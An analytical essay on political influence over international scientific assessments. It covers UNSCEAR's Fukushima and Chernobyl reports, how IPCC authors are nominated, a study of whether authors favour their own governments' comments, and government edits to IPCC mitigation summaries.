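This time no Japanese scientist belonged to the Expert Group that wrote the report or to the panel of critical reviewers. Makoto Akashi, a former Japanese representative on the committee, told Hattori (2022), in *UNSCEAR Final Report*, that the main authors chose about 500 studies from some 2,000 and the reviewers checked their selection criteria. However, Japanese scientists formed a separate working group, and some took part in the detailed dose calculations.

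If Japanese participation had made the first report reassuring, the second should have been more alarming. It was not, which is some evidence against a strong effect of Japanese involvement. It is weaker evidence against an effect of nomination in general, because a committee of state appointees, most of them from countries with nuclear power, still had to approve the text.

The second report also has critics. Hamaoka, in *The novel terminology 'discernible' undiscerned Conclusions*, points out that UNSCEAR itself inferred 16 to 50 thyroid cancers caused by radiation among girls exposed before birth or up to the age of five. The committee had calculated that statistics could not detect an excess of 50 or fewer. Its press release did not explain this, and a Japanese television station told viewers that there were no health effects from radiation. Even Hattori's sympathetic interview is subtitled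 "No health effects on Fukushima residents due to radiation exposure". This part of the critique is hard to dispute, since UNSCEAR had a clear definition and left it out of the text that journalists were most likely to read.

Hamaoka also challenges the committee's explanation for the thyroid cancers that doctors did find. Ultrasound scans of about 300,000 young people in Fukushima found about 300 confirmed or suspected cases. UNSCEAR attributed the excess to the scans, which can detect tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed. It argued that the cancers had appeared within one to three years, while those after Chernobyl took four or five, and that there was no excess among children exposed before the age of five, the group most affected after Chernobyl.

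Hamaoka replies that large-scale screening near Chernobyl began only four or five years after the accident, so few people were looking for early cases. Later rounds of scans in Fukushima also found 16 cancers in the youngest group. These points weaken the comparison with Chernobyl, but they do not show that radiation caused the Fukushima cases. The low doses also support the committee's view, as does a survey of about 4,000 young people in three largely unaffected prefectures, where scans found thyroid nodules and cysts even more often than in Fukushima.

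A third objection concerns statistical power, the chance that a study would detect a real effect of a given size. In the main text, UNSCEAR wrote that doses were too low to expect distinctive increases in breast cancer or other solid cancers. But in a technical attachment, it calculated that a study of solid cancers among girls exposed at age ten would have a power of 80%, the usual standard for a good study. UNSCEAR called this a "potential exception" and listed four caveats, which Hamaoka finds unconvincing. Even if the caveats hold, the main text is firmer than the analysis behind it.

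Hamaoka raised the point about undetectable thyroid cancers with UNSCEAR's team at a meeting in Tokyo in July 2022. According to Hamaoka, team member Mikhail Balonov replied only that "it is difficult to determine significance level".

### The budget after the 2000 Chernobyl report

Some members thought governments were punishing the committee for being too reassuring. In 2000 UNSCEAR published an assessment of the 1986 Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union. Poland's representative, Zbigniew Jaworowski, summed it up as finding "practically no adverse radiation effects" in the exposed population, but his summary left out the thyroid cancers. According to United Nations minutes, doctors had reported more than 6,000 cases by 2008 among people exposed as children or adolescents, and UNSCEAR attributed a large share of them to contaminated milk. It had found no consistent evidence of other health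 effects from radiation in the general public.

Two years after the report, the committee was close to collapse. Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002) put the committee's 2002–03 budget at $674,000, about half its level a decade earlier. The committee cancelled its annual meeting. Jaworowski said that UNSCEAR's activities had "all but stopped" because it had "dared" to publish the Chernobyl findings.

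The committee's scientific secretary, Norman Gentner, instead attributed the cuts to cost-cutting across the UN and to UNSCEAR having no secretary in place when officials negotiated the budget. The dates mostly support him. Money for outside consultants had already fallen from $180,000 to $52,000 by the 2000–01 budget, which the UN would have settled before the Chernobyl report came out. The next budget halved that amount, and resentment of the report could have played some part in that cut. But the committee was still short of money in 2013, when a Venezuelan delegate speaking for the South American bloc Mercosur told the UN General Assembly that the committee's trust fund chronically lacked resources.

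## How IPCC authors are nominated, and whether they favour their own governments

A state can appoint someone to UNSCEAR without anyone else's approval, but a group of scientists must approve a government's candidates for the IPCC, and it turns most of them down. For the sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, the IPCC received 2,858 nominations from 105 countries and appointed 721 people from 90 countries, about one nominee in four. For the seventh, now in progress, it appointed 664 of 3,771 nominees, fewer than one in five.

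### From focal point to bureau

The IPCC's secretariat starts the search for authors by writing to the focal points and other nominators to ask for names. Britain's focal point works in the energy ministry, according to the British government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025). The focal point mainly supports people who work at British institutions, and refers British citizens based abroad to their host country's focal point.

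A country's authors are therefore the people who work there, and many are foreigners. In an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, Tandon (2025) counted 59 authors working in Britain, more than in any other country. Of these, 28 were citizens of other countries. Thirteen authors worked in Saudi Arabia, one of them for the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five authors were Saudi citizens.

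The focal point assesses the applications and decides which to forward. How selective this step is depends on the country. In *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, Hughes reports that 154 people applied in Britain for the fifth assessment. A small panel of experts reviewed the applications, and the government forwarded them all. In the IPCC's early days, many British nominees were scientists whom officials already knew through research contracts with the environment ministry, and they came from a handful of institutions such as the Met Office's Hadley Centre.

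The bureau of each working group then chooses from the nominees. The three working groups cover physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation, which means cutting emissions. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) describes how the mitigation group's bureau reviewed 1,211 nominations. Support staff first sorted the nominees by expertise. The bureau's members then spent more than five weeks ranking them independently to find a coordinating lead author, four lead authors and a review editor for each of 15 chapters. After two rounds of online meetings, the members met in Geneva for three days and chose 222 people.

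The bureaux have to balance expertise and range of views against region, gender and previous IPCC experience. To judge scientific standing, they have used citation counts and scores such as the h-index, which rises with the number of well-cited papers a scientist has written. Hughes points out that these measures favour people who publish in English, often in journals edited in the United States.

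The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) gives enough detail to work out who did well in the physical science group:

| Nominees for the seventh assessment | Nominated | Chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,019 | 193 | 19% |
| Authors or review editors of earlier IPCC reports | 174 | 75 | 43% |
| New to these roles | 845 | 118 | 14% |
| Women | 321 | 83 | 26% |
| From South America | 61 | 19 | 31% |
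| From Africa | 95 | 22 | 23% |
| From Europe | 367 | 65 | 18% |
| From Asia | 308 | 41 | 13% |

People who had served before were three times as likely as newcomers to be chosen, which helps scientists whom the IPCC's leaders already know. If the bureau had picked names at random from the governments' lists, these rates would all be close to 19%. The mitigation group's bureau did not favour experienced nominees, choosing 17% of them and 20% of newcomers.

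A government therefore can't count on placing a particular scientist in a particular chapter. It can more easily keep one out, because if its focal point leaves her off the list, she needs an observer organisation or a bureau member to nominate her.

### Who never reaches the list

Some scientists miss out because their government nominates nobody. When the IPCC surveyed its focal points in 2009, half of those that replied from developing countries and countries with economies in transition said they had nominated no experts for the fourth assessment. Among those from developed countries, more than 90% had nominated someone. Only 38 of 194 member countries replied, and Hughes suspects the true figures are worse, because the focal points that replied were probably the more active ones.

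Other experts are not nominated even though their country nominates people. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by an organisation of national science academies, reported complaints from scientists in developing countries that their focal points either did not know the right experts or gave political considerations "more weight than scientific qualifications". This is the most direct evidence that some governments nominate for political reasons, but it does not show how often this happens. Researchers have no access to complete nomination records, so they cannot compare the people a government put forward with those it passed over.

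Scientists can bypass an unhelpful focal point by applying through an international organisation or a richer country. Half of the seventh assessment's authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% work there. Scientists working abroad probably also explain why the IPCC counts authors from 111 countries while Tandon, who went by place of work, counts 90. The bureaux don't seem to penalise candidates for a non-government nomination. Future Earth, an international research network, nominated 27 people and five were chosen, about the average success rate.

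### American authors without the American government

The United States has recently tested this alternative route on a large scale. In September 2024 the State Department was still inviting scientists to apply for an IPCC report on cities, according to *Open Call for Author Nominations* (2024), a notice from PI-CASC, a climate research centre in Hawaii. In February 2025 the new administration sent no delegates to the IPCC's plenary in Hangzhou, China, and the State Department has nominated nobody since. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reports that NASA also blocked one of its IPCC participants from attending the plenary and stopped funding a unit that supported the authors.

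In March 2025, ten American institutions with observer status, including Princeton, Yale and Rutgers, formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society. They set up a website where researchers could put themselves forward. By the April deadline the alliance had nominated more than 280 people, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*.

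Tandon counted 55 authors working in the United States for the seventh assessment, down from 74 for the sixth. The American share of all authors fell from about 10% to 8%, a fairly small drop for a country whose government had stopped taking part. The mix of institutions changed more. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, whom the IPCC lists as having retired in April 2025.

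On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to take the United States out of dozens of international bodies (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). They include the IPCC and IPBES, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The next day, the alliance said that more than 70 American citizens and US-based experts would continue in their IPCC roles.

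It has also raised money for their travel, which the State Department used to support. The IPCC expects governments that can afford it to pay for their authors to attend meetings. It has a trust fund for authors from developing countries, but it warned focal points in an August 2025 letter that it might be able to support only a few of them. Some scientists may therefore be selected but struggle to take part.

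The money problem has since got worse. In October 2026 the member governments met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree on a budget for the rest of the assessment. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), they also failed, for the sixth time in a row, to agree on when its main reports should come out. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal in wanting the reports on impacts and mitigation to appear after a UN review of climate action in 2028. That would be too late to inform the review, regardless of who writes the reports.

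### Matching comments to authors

In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, the political scientists Crippa and Bayer (2026) tested whether IPCC authors favour their own governments. They started with the 4,954 review comments that governments had sent on the draft summary for policymakers of the 2022 report on mitigation. Bayer and Crippa (2025) argue in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* that these comments concentrated on matters of national interest. For the 2026 study, they excluded 598 comments that referred to several passages, 253 that made several points, 304 from the European Union because it is not a single country, and 153 that only corrected the language, which left 3,646.

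Crippa and Bayer then had to work out who had dealt with each comment. Every comment gives the page and line number of the passage it refers to. Every passage in the summary ends with references to the chapters it draws on, and the IPCC publishes the names and workplaces of each chapter's authors. They could therefore calculate what share of the responsible authors worked in the country that had sent the comment.

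One American comment, for example, was a question about a figure on renewable energy: why did solar panels supply only 3% of the world's electricity and onshore wind 6%, when the two had about the same capacity? The figure drew on two chapters with twelve authors each. Four of the 24 authors worked in the United States, three at universities, so American academics made up 12.5% of the team. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity as solar panels of the same capacity.

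Two research assistants compared the draft with the revised text and recorded whether the authors had changed anything in response to each comment, and whether they had deleted anything. The assistants agreed on changes for 86% of comments and on deletions for 94%, and Crippa and Bayer settled the rest. On average, 31% of comments led to a change and 8% to a deletion.

This is a generous definition of acceptance, and it doesn't distinguish changes that improved the text from changes that made it worse. Crippa and Bayer treat the draft as a fair approximation of the science and the accepted comments as political influence. But the American comment about solar panels was a sensible question that led to a clearer caption.

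### How much shared nationality matters

Countries with many authors had more success with their comments. The American and German governments each got 37% of their comments accepted, and the Australian government 43%. However, rich countries also have larger ministries and better-trained staff, who may write better comments. Some passages are also easier to improve than others. Crippa and Bayer therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant:

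chance of acceptance = β × share of authors from the commenting country + country effect + passage effect

The country effect accounts for anything that makes a government's comments more or less successful across the whole summary, such as good English or a large staff. The passage effect accounts for anything that makes a passage more or less open to change. The remaining comparison is whether Britain, for example, does better than it usually does on passages with an unusually large share of British authors, after allowing for how other governments fare on those passages.

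Each additional percentage point of the team made up of academics from a government's own country raised its comments' chance of acceptance by about 0.7 percentage points (β = 0.007). British academics made up 12% of the team responsible for a passage on energy demand, which gives British comments an advantage of 8.4 points. Crippa and Bayer put it at about 9, presumably because they used the unrounded figure. A British comment on that passage that would otherwise have had a 31% chance of acceptance would have had about a 40% chance.

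The largest effect they report is a rise in the predicted chance of acceptance from 0.43, for a country with no academics on the team, to 0.63, for a country whose academics make up about a third of it. The 0.43 is higher than the 31% average, probably because it depends on which country and passage the model uses as its baseline, so the 20-point difference matters more than the two levels. Few countries will have had a third of the team. Britain supplied 19 of the report's 237 authors, or 8%. If British academics made up that share of every team, Britain would have gained about 5.6 points on average, or roughly 20 extra accepted comments out of the 381 it sent. That is a real advantage in a 40-page document, but most of the accepted British comments would have been accepted anyway.

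The results depended on which authors Crippa and Bayer counted. The table gives the change in the chance of acceptance, in percentage points, for each percentage-point increase in those authors' share of the team. The standard errors, in brackets, indicate how far an estimate might be off through chance alone.

| Authors counted | Any change to the text | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| University academics | +0.7 (0.1) | +0.2 (0.1) |
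| Academics and staff of research institutes | +0.5 (0.2) | +0.1 (0.1) |
| Everyone else | +0.5 (0.3) | 0.0 (0.2) |

The effect of academics on changes remained when Crippa and Bayer left out each country in turn, and when they considered only whether a team included any academic from the commenting country. Having at least one raised the chance of acceptance by about 7 percentage points.

The evidence on deletions is much weaker. The predicted chance of a deletion rises from 0.04 at the lowest share of academics to 0.08 at the highest, but the estimate isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. It is smaller in a logistic regression, a method designed for yes-or-no outcomes, and indistinguishable from zero. But it more than doubles when Crippa and Bayer leave out comments that their assistants had coded differently. These data don't settle whether there is an effect on deletions,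 which would matter because readers of the summary can't see what was removed.

Two other checks offer only limited reassurance. In the first, Crippa and Bayer found no advantage for purely editorial comments, where favouritism should make no difference. But there were only 153 of these, and the standard error was twice the size of the main effect, so the test would probably have missed an advantage if there was one. In the second, they repeated the analysis with only the authors who had helped to write the summary. This group had the most control over the text, so one would expect more favouritism, but having at least one academic from the commenting country in it raised the chance of acceptance by only about 4 percentage points.

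### Careers or orders

Crippa and Bayer argue that IPCC authors oblige their home governments because it helps their careers, not because governments tell them what to accept. Governments appoint people to national commissions and nominate them for international posts, so an author may want to seem cooperative. But Crippa and Bayer acknowledge that governments do not learn which author accepted their comment. An author therefore gains little by showing loyalty in this way.

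Their other suggestion is about research money. Suppose a government asks for more emphasis on hydrogen fuel, and one of the authors studies hydrogen. If she accepts the comment, the government gets the text it wanted without putting any pressure on her. The summary will also make her field look more important, and the ministry can later cite it when funding more hydrogen research.

Crippa and Bayer cite the authors who did not work in research as evidence against direct orders from governments. If governments gave orders, their own employees should be the most likely to follow them, but the analysis found no statistically significant effect among these authors.

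That is weak evidence, for two reasons. First, the group mixed ministry staff with employees of companies and international organisations. Only about 5% of the report's authors, roughly a dozen people, worked for national ministries. Second, the best estimate for the group was 0.5 points, the same as for academics and research-institute staff together. It wasn't statistically significant because the group was too small for a precise estimate. When Crippa and Bayer left out the comments on which their assistants had disagreed, the effect in this group rose to 0.6 points, became significant and matched the effect for academics. The data therefore don't show that government employees behave differently from professors, nor do they show that anyone gave orders.

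### The survey of authors

Crippa and Bayer also emailed all 1,201 IPCC authors from the fifth and sixth assessments in late 2025, and 225 of them, or 19%, took part in an anonymous survey. Some of the answers fit the career explanation. About 60% said visibility as an expert was a reason to become an author, 27% wanted to shape priorities for research funding, and 26% wanted a track record for future appointments. Two thirds thought IPCC reports mattered for their country's research strategy and funding. Almost half had felt a conflict between promoting their own research and protecting the report's integrity, or had heard colleagues describe one.

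However, these answers show that authors have careers to think about, not that they accept comments for that reason. Crippa and Bayer asked authors how plausible it was that they accept government comments in order to "seed their personal research agendas" into reports. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 meant "rather implausible" and 2 was neutral, the average answer, which the paper gives only in an appendix, was about 1.3. People may not want to admit to such a motive, or may not notice it in themselves, but on balance the authors' answers count against this explanation.

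Authors also disagreed about whether it matters which government a comment comes from. Some wrote that they judged comments on their merits. Others said that authors might fear retaliation, or that they took special care when rejecting comments from governments likely to push back hard. This suggests a different kind of influence, in which authors give way to governments that could cause trouble later, whether or not they work in those countries.

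### Six invented comments

In an experiment within the survey, each author saw six invented draft statements about climate change, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the text. In half of the cases, the comment appeared to come from the government of the country where the author worked, and in the other half from another government that Crippa and Bayer picked at random. The comments included a request to downgrade "high confidence" to "medium-to-high confidence" and another to remove the word "must" from a sentence about cutting emissions from coal, gas and oil.

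Before running the experiment, Crippa and Bayer registered their prediction that authors would accept more comments from their own government than from others. The 167 authors in the analysis instead accepted about 48% of comments from their own government and about 54% of those from other governments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference among academics was smaller and in the same direction.

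The experiment does not support favouritism, but its sample was too small to rule it out. Crippa and Bayer calculate that they would have needed about 400 authors to detect a difference of that size reliably. Detecting a 7-point effect, like the one they found when a team of real authors included at least one academic from the commenting country, would take fewer, but still more than they had.

The only significant result was that authors who did not work in research were 18 or 19 percentage points less likely to accept a comment from their own government. Crippa and Bayer suggest that these authors were overcorrecting, because they are the ones others might suspect of representing their governments. But there were only 19 of them, and the difference shrank and mostly lost significance when the analysis left out comments the authors had found unrealistic, so it may well be a fluke.

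### How well the null result is explained

Crippa and Bayer give two reasons why favouritism might occur in real reviews but not in their experiment. In a real review, authors can check a comment against the long underlying report and use that report to justify accepting it. Several participants complained that they could not do this in the experiment. Authors in a real review also decide as a team, which makes it hard to blame any one of them for favouring a government. In the experiment, each participant decided alone and may have wanted to look impartial.

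Both explanations are possible, but Crippa and Bayer admit that they came up with them after seeing the result. The first could just as easily have explained the opposite result, since an author who cannot check a comment might well fall back on trust in her own country's ministry. The second seems to need people's choices to have been much more exposed than they were, because the survey was anonymous and no colleague or government could see what anyone had chosen. People do sometimes give respectable answers even in anonymous surveys, though, and a label naming their own government may have made the purpose easy to guess.

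Splitting the results by subject doesn't resolve this either. Authors were about 9 or 10 percentage points more likely to accept their own government's comments on statements about physical science, a borderline significant result. On mitigation, the subject of the real comments that Crippa and Bayer analysed, they were about 12 points less likely to do so, but this estimate was not significant.

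A simpler explanation would account for both the real comments and the experiment. A government may write better comments on subjects in which its country has many experts. Suppose that British universities are especially good at research on energy demand. The IPCC will then choose British academics to write about it, and the British ministry will have well-informed people to consult when it comments on that passage. Its comments will be more accurate than usual, and the authors will accept more of them without favouring Britain.

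The regression can't rule this out. The country effect accounts for Britain's general strengths, and the passage effect accounts for whatever is special about the passage for all governments, but neither accounts for Britain's particular strength in one subject. Crippa and Bayer also controlled for each comment's length, readability and variety of vocabulary, but none of these measures whether the comment was right. They found that governments were no more likely to comment on passages that their own academics had handled, but a government could send the same number of comments and still write better ones.

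In the experiment, each comment had the same wording whichever government's name appeared on it, so no government could gain from being better informed. The advantage seen in the real review disappeared, as expected if it came from better comments. With so few participants, this gives only some support to that simpler explanation. A better test would remove the governments' names from the real comments, ask outside experts to rate their accuracy, and check whether shared nationality still made a difference among comments of equal quality.

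### Shared nationality and nomination

Even if the favouritism is real, nomination may not be the cause. Nearly every author in the study had been nominated, usually by a government, so there was no sizeable group of unnominated authors to compare them with. Crippa and Bayer measured whether an author worked in the country that sent the comment. A German professor counts as German in their data whether Germany's focal point nominated her, an observer organisation did, or the bureau found her through her publications. If she is more receptive to German comments, the reason could be her research funding, her colleagues or the policy debates she follows at home, all of which would affect her however she was selected.

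Crippa and Bayer could not compare authors from the same country who were nominated by different routes, because they could not get the nomination records. The US government nominated none of the seventh assessment's American authors, so researchers might have compared how these authors treated American comments with how their predecessors did, many of whom were nominated through the State Department. But the United States, which sent more comments on the 2022 summary than any other government, is leaving the IPCC and will probably send none on the next one.

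## What governments changed in the IPCC's summaries on cutting emissions

The IPCC's summaries on mitigation describe who emits greenhouse gases and what would reduce emissions. Governments argue about the same questions in the UN climate talks, often through the same delegates, so these summaries are a good place to look for politically motivated changes. Delegates at the 2014 approval meeting deleted an entire topic, while much of the pressure in 2022 concerned single words and phrases.

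### The country groups in the 2014 summary

The IPCC was finishing its fifth assessment while governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement of 2015. Under the older Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had numerical emissions targets, and the UN's list of developed countries dated from 1992. The draft mitigation summary also sorted countries into four income groups, from low to high, and compared the groups' emissions. This put Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which count as developing countries in the UN talks, in the high-income group.

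Governments had already argued over how to classify countries when they sent written comments on the draft. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) quotes many of these comments, mostly without naming the country. One government objected to a statement that developed countries "bear much of the causal responsibility for climate change", calling it "biased and factually incorrect" because developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the summary concentrated on the years from 2000 to 2010 and left out emissions per person. Neither government disputed a measurement. The statement about responsibility was defensible, because developed countries had produced the other 52% with a much smaller population. China was right that looking only at a recent decade makes countries that industrialised early look better.

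The authors changed some of the text before the approval meeting opened in Berlin on 7 April 2014. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), a record of the meeting by a service that covers environmental negotiations, experts and governments had sent more than 38,000 comments in a written review. After the review, the authors removed a paragraph in one section about international cooperation and how to share the effort fairly. They also removed a reference to the UN climate treaty's objective of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. At the meeting, Venezuela, supported by Bolivia, asked for the reference to be restored.

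Saudi Arabia and China also wanted at the meeting to keep a sentence saying that the report did not recommend particular goals for cutting emissions. Switzerland, Tanzania and Norway thought the sentence unnecessary because IPCC reports are not supposed to prescribe anything. The delegates agreed to say instead that the report assesses the options without recommending any. The United States questioned the phrase "global commons" because readers might not understand it.

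The delegates could not reach a similar compromise on the income groups, even after a contact group met over three days. They then deleted four figures, all the related paragraphs and every reference to the relevant parts of the full report. Opponents of the income groups said they were worried that policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations on a new climate agreement. This was an objection to how people might use the figures, and it would have applied even if the figures were accurate.

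Saudi Arabia also made a scientific objection. In its statement to the final session, reproduced in *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014), it argued that grouping countries by income could distort comparisons of emissions because some countries move between groups over time. The objection has some merit. Suppose the authors sort countries by their 2010 income and trace each group's emissions back to 1970. Countries whose economies grew quickly will have moved into the richer groups, and their emissions will usually have grown quickly too. The steep rise in those groups' emissions would then partly reflect how the authors grouped the countries. But one of the alternatives Saudi Arabia preferred, dividing countries into developed and developing, puts Qatar in the same group as Bolivia. A note explaining the limits of the income groups would have answered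 the scientific objection without deleting the figures.

The income groups stayed in the full report and its technical summary. Saudi Arabia told the meeting that it found them "unacceptable" and would not consider itself bound by them. Ten other countries, including India, Egypt, Malaysia and the Maldives, supported its statement. Bolivia separately made a similar reservation.

Some of the authors made the dispute public. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the mitigation group, and his colleague Jan Minx wrote about it in the journal *Science*, as did David Victor and two co-authors. The deleted figures appeared there too. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue", because it was linked to what each country would have to do under the new agreement. Delegates also deleted text on international cooperation that Robert Stavins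 had drafted. He complained in a letter to the IPCC's bureau and later published the letter and the missing text on his blog. Hughes quotes his account of the small closed meetings, where he says government representatives "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". Stavins was not a neutral observer, since he had lost his own text, but the reason opponents gave for objecting to the income groups supports his description.

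### "Phase-out" and "unabated" in 2022

The draft of the next mitigation summary referred to "the phase-out of fossil fuels". In *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, Hai (2025) reports from governments' written comments that Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove this phrase. China proposed replacing it with a "phase down of unabated coal power" and a phase-out of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies, close to what governments had agreed at the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow. "Unabated" means that the carbon dioxide from burning the fuel is not captured. The published summary uses "phase-out" only once, for facilities with high emissions rather than for fossil fuels.

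Hai attributes the change to lobbying during the approval process. But the requests he cites come from written comments that governments sent on the final draft before the approval meeting. The comments show what three governments wanted, but not whether the authors dropped the phrase when they revised the draft or delegates removed it at the meeting.

Hughes found seven occasions in the record of the 2022 meeting on which Saudi Arabia asked to add the word "unabated" to sentences about reducing emissions. The addition can be accurate, since a power station that captures most of its carbon dioxide does much less harm to the climate. But it also narrows a sentence about using less fossil fuel so that it covers only fuel used without carbon capture, which leaves room for oil and gas producers to keep selling.

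When delegates can't remove a finding, they can still make it less prominent. At the 2023 approval meeting for the report that combined the whole assessment, Germany wanted one paragraph to put less emphasis on carbon capture and to mention its limits. An oil-rich country replied that any extra context "should include benefits", according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*. The limits ended up in a footnote.

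Leaving a phrase out of an IPCC summary can affect later debates. At the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023, the conference president, from the United Arab Emirates, said there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels in order to limit warming to 1.5°C. A spokesperson later said this was simply "quoting the science". Hai argues that the president could say this partly because the IPCC's mitigation report had so little about a phase-out. But a short summary can omit a phrase for many reasons, and the omission is weak evidence of what the underlying research found.

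The 2022 meeting took place online over two weeks. Bayer, Crippa, Hughes and colleagues found in *Government participation in virtual negotiations* (2024) that governments sent larger delegations to the online meetings, but that time differences reduced how often some of them spoke, especially countries in the Pacific, East Asia and Latin America. Hughes calculates that, across the three working groups' approval meetings for the sixth assessment, the European Union and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

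Summaries usually get longer as governments work on them, even when they lose politically sensitive passages. A 2016 study by Katharine Mach and colleagues, cited by Hughes, found average increases of 17% to 53% in the fourth and fifth assessments. Hughes reports that the 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53. Bayer and Crippa measure its length in words, which depends less on layout, and report an increase from 17,359 to 22,212, or 28%. Hughes attributes the growth to the approval process, while Bayer and Crippa attribute it to the written review, so these figures don't show how much text each stage added.

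Much of the extra text comes from governments asking for definitions, caveats and additional findings. Hughes suspects that some governments wanted the 2022 summary to be long so that fewer people would absorb its message. That is possible, but the summary would also have grown if governments sincerely wanted to include more findings.

### Which passages governments comment on

In 2022, only 42 of the IPCC's 195 member governments sent written comments on the draft mitigation summary, though the European Union also commented. Bayer and Crippa divided the draft into 40 passages and matched 4,347 comments to them, leaving out the EU's comments and any that did not refer to a particular passage.

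Countries with more oil wealth per person sent more comments. Bayer and Crippa's simplest model predicts about three comments per passage from Spain, which has almost no oil, nearly nine from Norway, and nearly thirteen from Saudi Arabia. The Saudi figure is very uncertain, ranging from about 6 to 29, because few countries have nearly as much oil.

One passage said industry would need carbon capture "for remaining CO2", meaning emissions left over after other measures. Norway, a major oil and gas producer, asked the authors to delete those words, which would have removed a limit on the role of carbon capture. Saint Lucia, a Caribbean island threatened by rising seas, wanted to add a footnote about the technology's possible drawbacks.

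Bayer and Crippa also tested whether governments paid particular attention to subjects that affected their economies or safety. The table shows the increase in the chance that a government commented at least once on a relevant passage. The first three rows compare a country one standard deviation above the average with an average country, and the last row compares small island states with other countries.

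| National interest | Relevant passages | Increase in the chance of commenting |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial sector | Carbon capture | About 40 percentage points |
| Large agricultural sector | Farming, forests and land use | About 40 points |
| High beef consumption | Farming, forests and land use | About 15 points |
| Small island state | Carbon capture | About 15 points, not statistically significant |

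These results show which subjects governments care about, but not whether their comments were wrong or whether the authors accepted them. A country with a lot of farmland has good reasons to check a report's claims about farming. Bayer and Crippa similarly say that some governments are trying to correct a global report that leaves out local conditions, while others are trying to obstruct it.

### Who sides with whom at approval meetings

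The written comments show what each government wanted on its own. To find out which governments took the same side, Hai used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's records of six approval meetings, one for each working group's summary in the fifth and sixth assessments. The summaries contained 574 statements. Hai counted a country as opposing the draft of a statement if it asked for a change, and as supporting the draft if it resisted someone else's change. In one case, India and Saudi Arabia proposed a change that New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Ireland resisted, so he counted the first two as opposing the draft and the other four as supporting it.

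Hai then estimated where countries stood on a single line, much as political scientists place members of a parliament by how they vote. He measured agreement between pairs of countries, using the 86 that had taken part at least twice. Early industrialisers such as the United States were at one end of the line and large emerging economies such as India were at the other. Small countries were mostly in the middle. Hai thinks this is mainly because their delegations were too small to intervene often, so their position on the line doesn't show that their views were moderate.

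He compared these positions with two possible explanations, a country's total greenhouse gas emissions and its support for the international order led by the United States, which researchers estimate from votes in the UN General Assembly. The voting-based estimate explained 48% of the variation in countries' positions at the IPCC, and emissions explained 13%.

Each percentage is a share of the variation that the other factor leaves unexplained. Taken alone, UN alignment explains about 42% of the variation, and emissions explain less than 5%. By either measure, the main division was between the older industrial powers and newer ones such as India and China, rather than between large polluters and the countries most at risk from climate change. The older and newer powers disagree about who should bear the cost of cutting emissions, and the 2014 fight over income groups was one such dispute.

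Hai's measure of UN alignment also reflects wealth, colonial history and much else, so it doesn't show that foreign policy caused these positions. The pattern might also partly reflect who wrote the drafts. Hughes found that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in these two assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied about a third. Rich countries may defend the draft partly because scientists who work there wrote it and framed the problem in a way that seems natural to them. Approval then gives other countries a chance to challenge choices they had less say in. This would be an effect of author selection even if no author favoured her own government's comments.

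### Why rivals might agree on uncertain science

Hai theorises that more certain science could lead large polluters that are political opponents, such as the United States and China, to argue more. Both would benefit from a report that made the case for deep cuts look weaker, but they disagree about which of them should cut more. They can set that disagreement aside when a finding is uncertain and jointly emphasise the uncertainty. A firm finding leaves them little uncertainty to emphasise, so they argue about who is responsible instead.

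Governments negotiated the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, before the period Hai studied. The science was much less certain then. According to Hughes, the American delegation wanted to emphasise the uncertainty, while the Soviet Union wanted to add caveats and mention possible benefits for farming. Although they were long-time rivals, both governments wanted a less alarming text.

To test the theory, Hai gave each pair of countries a score for each statement. The score was 100 if they took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides and 0 if they did not interact. He also rated the uncertainty of each statement from 1, for findings such as those with "very high confidence", to 4, for those with low confidence or about even odds. His Table 3 reports how a pair's score depends on the distance between the two countries at the UN. In the version with the most controls, the effect of one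 extra standard deviation of distance is:

change in agreement score = −0.265 + 0.030 × uncertainty

The second number is the interaction term, which measures how the effect of distance varies with uncertainty. One standard deviation of distance lowers the score by 0.235 for the most certain findings (−0.265 + 0.030), but only by 0.145 for the least certain (−0.265 + 0.120). Countries that oppose each other at the UN still disagree more than others about uncertain findings, but the gap is smaller than for certain ones.

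Hai describes the interaction term as negative in the text, but his table gives it as positive. The text is probably mistaken, because only a positive sign fits his conclusion. A negative sign would mean that opponents clash more over uncertain science. The term is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.014.

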